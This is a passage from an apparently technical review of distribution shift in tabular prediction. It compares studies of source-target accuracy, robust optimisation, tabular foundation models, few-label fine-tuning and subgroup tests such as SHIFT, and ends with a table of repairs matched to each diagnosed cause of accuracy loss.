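Gardner and colleagues report the opposite result for tabular data. Across TableShift's 15 tasks and 19 methods, source and target accuracy correlated at 0.81 (R² = 0.66). They conclude that improving a model's source accuracy is likely to improve its target accuracy too.

Most of the conflict probably comes from pooling the tasks. Some tasks are much easier than others, and easy tasks tend to stay easy after a shift. Across the six TableShift tasks listed in the previous section, XGBoost's source and target accuracies have a correlation of 0.75. This correlation comes from a single model, so it doesn't show whether better models stay better. A pooled trend can therefore look strong even if the ranking of models within each task is random.

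The studies also plotted different models. Gardner and colleagues tuned each method on source data and kept only its best version, which excluded the kind of badly configured models that Liu and colleagues included. The shifts Gardner and colleagues tested were also often milder. On their income task, which compares regions instead of single states, their reference tree model lost only 1.25 points. The results furthest from their trend came from public coverage, HELOC, ASSISTments and a task about college completion rates, where the same model lost between 11 and 34 points. The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because in both, the trend is weakest on some of the tasks with the largest losses.

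The newest evidence, from July 2026, is similar. Loza and colleagues found that tabular foundation models with a higher ROC-AUC in the source tended to have a higher one in the target. On HELOC, however, the models all scored between 0.70 and 0.74 in the source and varied more in the target. Two versions of a model called TabICL did best in the target after only moderate source results. The source ranking may have been mostly noise, because the source test set had just 278 records, which gives a single ROC-AUC a standard error of about 0.04.

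A weak linear relationship between source and target accuracy does not prove concept shift either. Miller and colleagues found that networks with about 95 percent accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 to 95 percent at a new one. They attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in staining and imaging, which change the inputs. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested more than 31,000 networks on 172 pairs of image datasets and found a clear linear relationship in only some pairs. In other pairs, networks with almost the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, all the networks failed on the target, or there was no visible pattern.

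Better source accuracy did not systematically mean worse target accuracy in any source-target pair studied, and source accuracy was still the best single predictor available from source data. Accuracy on a third dataset, different from both source and target, predicted target accuracy better. A modeller with labelled data from several states could therefore hold one state out and use accuracy on it to choose a model, although that state may differ from the source in other ways than the target does.

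For neural networks, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests a way to check for a linear trend in accuracy without target labels. It compares how often pairs of networks make the same prediction on source data with how often they do so on target data. In its experiments, agreement followed nearly the same line as accuracy when the accuracy trend was strong, and had only a weak linear trend when the accuracy trend was weak. The check can fail under concept shift because agreement depends only on the inputs and the models, so it would be the same if every target label were reversed.

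### Robust training against ordinary training

Distributionally robust optimization looks like a natural answer to an unknown shift. It chooses the model f that solves

min_f max_{Q′: D(Q′, P) ≤ ρ} E_{Q′}[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here D is a distance between distributions, and the radius ρ sets how far the imagined target Q′ may be from the source. A larger radius guards against bigger shifts, but the worst distribution in the set may be very different from the real target.

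In the college example, suppose the set contains every distribution that at most doubles the weight of any source record. The worst one for each rule doubles the weight of that rule's errors, so rule A's error rises from 20 to 40 percent and rule B's from 40 to 80 percent. DRO therefore selects A, as ordinary training does, although B is better under the concept shift. The same happens with 0–1 loss whenever the set limits only how unevenly its distributions can weight individual records, because the worst-case error then never falls as the ordinary error rises. In practice, DRO methods train with smoother losses and can produce a different model, but they still use no information about the target.

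Liu and colleagues found that DRO did well on the mobility, taxi and age-shift pairs and worse on the other four, and that its results varied a lot with its settings. Class-balancing methods, which give rare classes or groups more weight, performed about the same as the XGBoost models they were built on. So did fairness methods, which limit differences in predictions or errors between groups such as men and women. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven targets, but their accuracy drops were no smaller than those of other methods. They seem to do well in the target mainly because they start with higher accuracy.

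TableShift's results are consistent with this. No method consistently beat boosted trees in the target domain, and methods designed for robustness tended to reduce the accuracy drop by being less accurate in the source domain. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had earlier compared more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets and found that tree-based models performed well across demographic groups, even compared with robustness and fairness methods. That study is weaker evidence about concept shift, because Liu and colleagues found low regret in several comparisons of this kind.

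In their latest revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (August 2025), Liu and colleagues again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. They also found that the type of model underlying a DRO method and how well it was tuned mattered more than the set of distributions or its radius. Much of the theoretical work on DRO concerns the choice of that set, so a researcher comparing two sets should first make sure that both versions use the same type of model and are tuned equally carefully.

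Tabular foundation models have not clearly changed this. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2 with XGBoost on nine numerical datasets from *WhyShift* and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both concept shift and covariate shift, but by a smaller margin under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so other differences in the data could explain why the margins differed.

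Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) do report large gains in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. They trained a model on millions of artificial datasets whose underlying causal relations change gradually over time. Given a new table of dated records, the model estimates how the relations are changing and extends the trend. Across 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, its accuracy on later records was 74.4 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the strongest competitor. It was built for small datasets and needs labelled records from several periods, which most methods in the state comparisons did not have.

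### Finding where the relation changed

A modeller with some labelled target records can use Liu and colleagues' four-step method to look for the kinds of people whose outcomes differ most between the source and target data.

1. Train a domain classifier and compute the same weights as in DISDE, so that the weighted source and target records both resemble the shared distribution.
2. Train one XGBoost model on the weighted source records and another on the weighted target records.
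3. Measure how much their predictions differ for each input x, |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree to these differences. Each branch of the tree describes a group in a few simple rules, and the groups with large differences are the regions of interest.

Without the weights in the second step, each model would mainly fit the cases common in its own data. The two models' predictions for a group could then differ just because one model had hardly trained on that group.

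For California and Puerto Rico, this procedure identified the college-educated jobs that made Liu and colleagues think of English proficiency. The tree's rules also limited the group to women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week. When they repeated the procedure with neural networks, they found a similar group with no restriction on occupation, made up of college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35.5 hours a week.

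They then tested whether the region could guide data collection by adding either 250 random Puerto Ricans or 250 from the region to the California training data and retraining five kinds of models. Adding cases from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more. Concentrating the new cases makes sense when source records far outnumber them. If a tenth of 20,000 Californians and a tenth of Puerto Ricans belong to the region, 250 random Puerto Ricans add only about 25 cases to the 2,000 already there, while sampling only from the region adds all 250.

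The test has limited practical use because finding the region already requires labelled target data. Liu and colleagues had 4,000 labelled target records, far more than the 250 they added. A modeller with that many labels could train on them instead. The procedure would be more useful if a small first sample were enough to find the region, but we can't tell from a single pair of places whether it is.

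Target labels can also help in a less demanding way, by guiding the choice of each method's settings. Choosing settings by accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico instead of California substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. More elaborate ways of choosing settings from California data alone, such as looking at the worst-served group, made no clear difference.

### Fine-tuning on 32 target labels

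Zeng and colleagues tried to repair models using only a few labelled records from the target state. They took neural networks trained on language-model features of the census records, continued training each one on 32 of these labelled records, and used another 32 to choose the settings. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the rarer label.

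On public coverage, this fine-tuning raised macro F1 by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the most concept shift, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550. These averages imply a gain of about 0.2 points in the other 2,050 pairs. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the pairs with the most concept shift, as one would expect if the new labels were correcting for it.

The benefit also depended on the task. Some of the gain could have come from having more labels, so Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using 64 labels. On mobility and public coverage, using half for fine-tuning and half for choosing settings was clearly better than using all 64 for choosing settings. On income, it was only marginally better.

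The effect of language-model features also varied by task. In the 500 pairs with the most concept shift, replacing the census columns with these features raised a neural network's macro F1 by 2.4 points on income and 9.9 on mobility, before any fine-tuning. On public coverage, the same change lowered the score, and the network beat XGBoost only after fine-tuning, by 2.2 points. Adding text about each state helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

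These are averages over hundreds of pairs, and the result for one state could be quite different. If a model is right 75 percent of the time, its accuracy measured on 32 labelled records has a standard error of nearly 8 points. A modeller with so few labels could easily choose the wrong settings, or fail to notice that fine-tuning had made the model worse.

### Testing for harmed subgroups

Even a good average repair can leave some people worse off. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, looks for such people in two stages. The first is the subgroup test described earlier. For concept shift, with a tolerance τ, it checks whether any large enough subgroup A has

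E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X) | X ∈ A] > τ.

There are too many subgroups to test one by one. SHIFT instead uses part of the data to estimate the two conditional risks and pick out the people for whom the rise seems to exceed τ. It then tests that group on the remaining data, so it is unlikely to confirm a group that looked bad only by chance.

If the first stage finds a problem, the second looks for variables that could explain it. For concept shift, it tests whether adjusting the source model's probabilities according to one variable, or a small set of them, would account for the extra loss in every subgroup. SHIFT flags a variable when the data do not rule it out as an explanation. With few records, the test can rule out very little, so a flagged variable is worth investigating but may not be a cause.

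In simulations with 8,000 records each from the source and the target, SHIFT's first stage detected a concept shift confined to a subgroup in 56 percent of trials, compared with 26 and 6 percent for two standard tests. It detected a covariate shift in 94 percent, compared with 0 and 46 percent. SHIFT is clearly better than the alternatives, but a negative result with a few thousand records is only weak evidence that there is no concept shift.

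In the first real example, a neural network trained to predict public insurance coverage in Nebraska lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT detected harm from both kinds of shift. The subgroup it identified for concept shift made up about half of the Louisiana data, and the model's accuracy on it fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain the losses, so the researchers updated the model only for that subgroup, using only those variables, and compared this with retraining the model for everyone.

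| Model | ROC-AUC, everyone | ROC-AUC, affected subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 |
| Retrained for everyone, all variables | 0.730 | 0.673 |
| Updated for the subgroup, demographic variables | 0.748 | 0.677 |

Both updates helped, and the targeted one did slightly better, though its 95 percent interval for everyone (0.728 to 0.768) overlaps with that of full retraining (0.710 to 0.750). The researchers' larger claim is that full retraining harmed another subgroup, where its ROC-AUC was 0.418 (0.246 to 0.592), against 0.664 (0.468 to 0.836) for the targeted update. But these intervals are very wide, and the researchers chose that subgroup because the retrained model had got worse there, which favours the targeted update.

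The second example is the hospital-readmission model, which lost 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. In one subgroup, which made up 42 percent of the new hospital's patients, it lost 15.4 points through covariate shift. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits most strongly for both kinds of shift, and the two hospitals turned out to have extracted this variable differently. After the researchers corrected the difference, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from covariate shift.

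### Choosing a repair

The easiest repair depends on why accuracy fell. The table lists the repairs that Cai and colleagues suggest for DISDE's three terms and adds other causes of accuracy loss.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try first | Effort likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cases common to both places were already harder than average in the source | Give those source records more weight | Collecting new target labels |
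| The target has cases that were rare or missing in the source | Collect labelled cases of that kind, preferably in the target | Reweighting the few source records available |
| Only the label frequencies changed | Reweight the classes | Searching for new columns |
| An unrecorded variable changed the relation | Add the variable, if it varies within the source | Collecting more source records with the same columns |
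| The relation changed for unknown reasons | Collect target labels, especially where outcomes differ most | Aligning the input distributions |
| The two places record a column differently | Correct the data | Retraining on the faulty column |

Under the concept shift in the college example, a million more source records would only confirm rule A, which is right 65 percent of the time in the target. A small target sample would be much more useful. Most graduates there earn less than $50,000, and a random sample of 30 labelled graduates would show this about 82 percent of the time, rising to about 97 percent with 100 graduates. Switching to rule B would raise accuracy to 75 percent.

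The opposite mistake is to treat covariate shift as concept shift. New labels from the covariate-shifted target would only confirm that rule A is still the best. A new column might improve predictions there, but it would also improve them in the source and would not need to explain any difference between the two places.

Even when concept shift is correctly diagnosed, retraining may recover nothing because the old model is still the best one, as with the fall to 60 percent. Before paying for a full set of target labels, a modeller can train a model on a small labelled sample from the target and check whether it does better than the old one. If it doesn't, and the sample is large enough to detect a useful difference, the remaining option is to record new information about each case.
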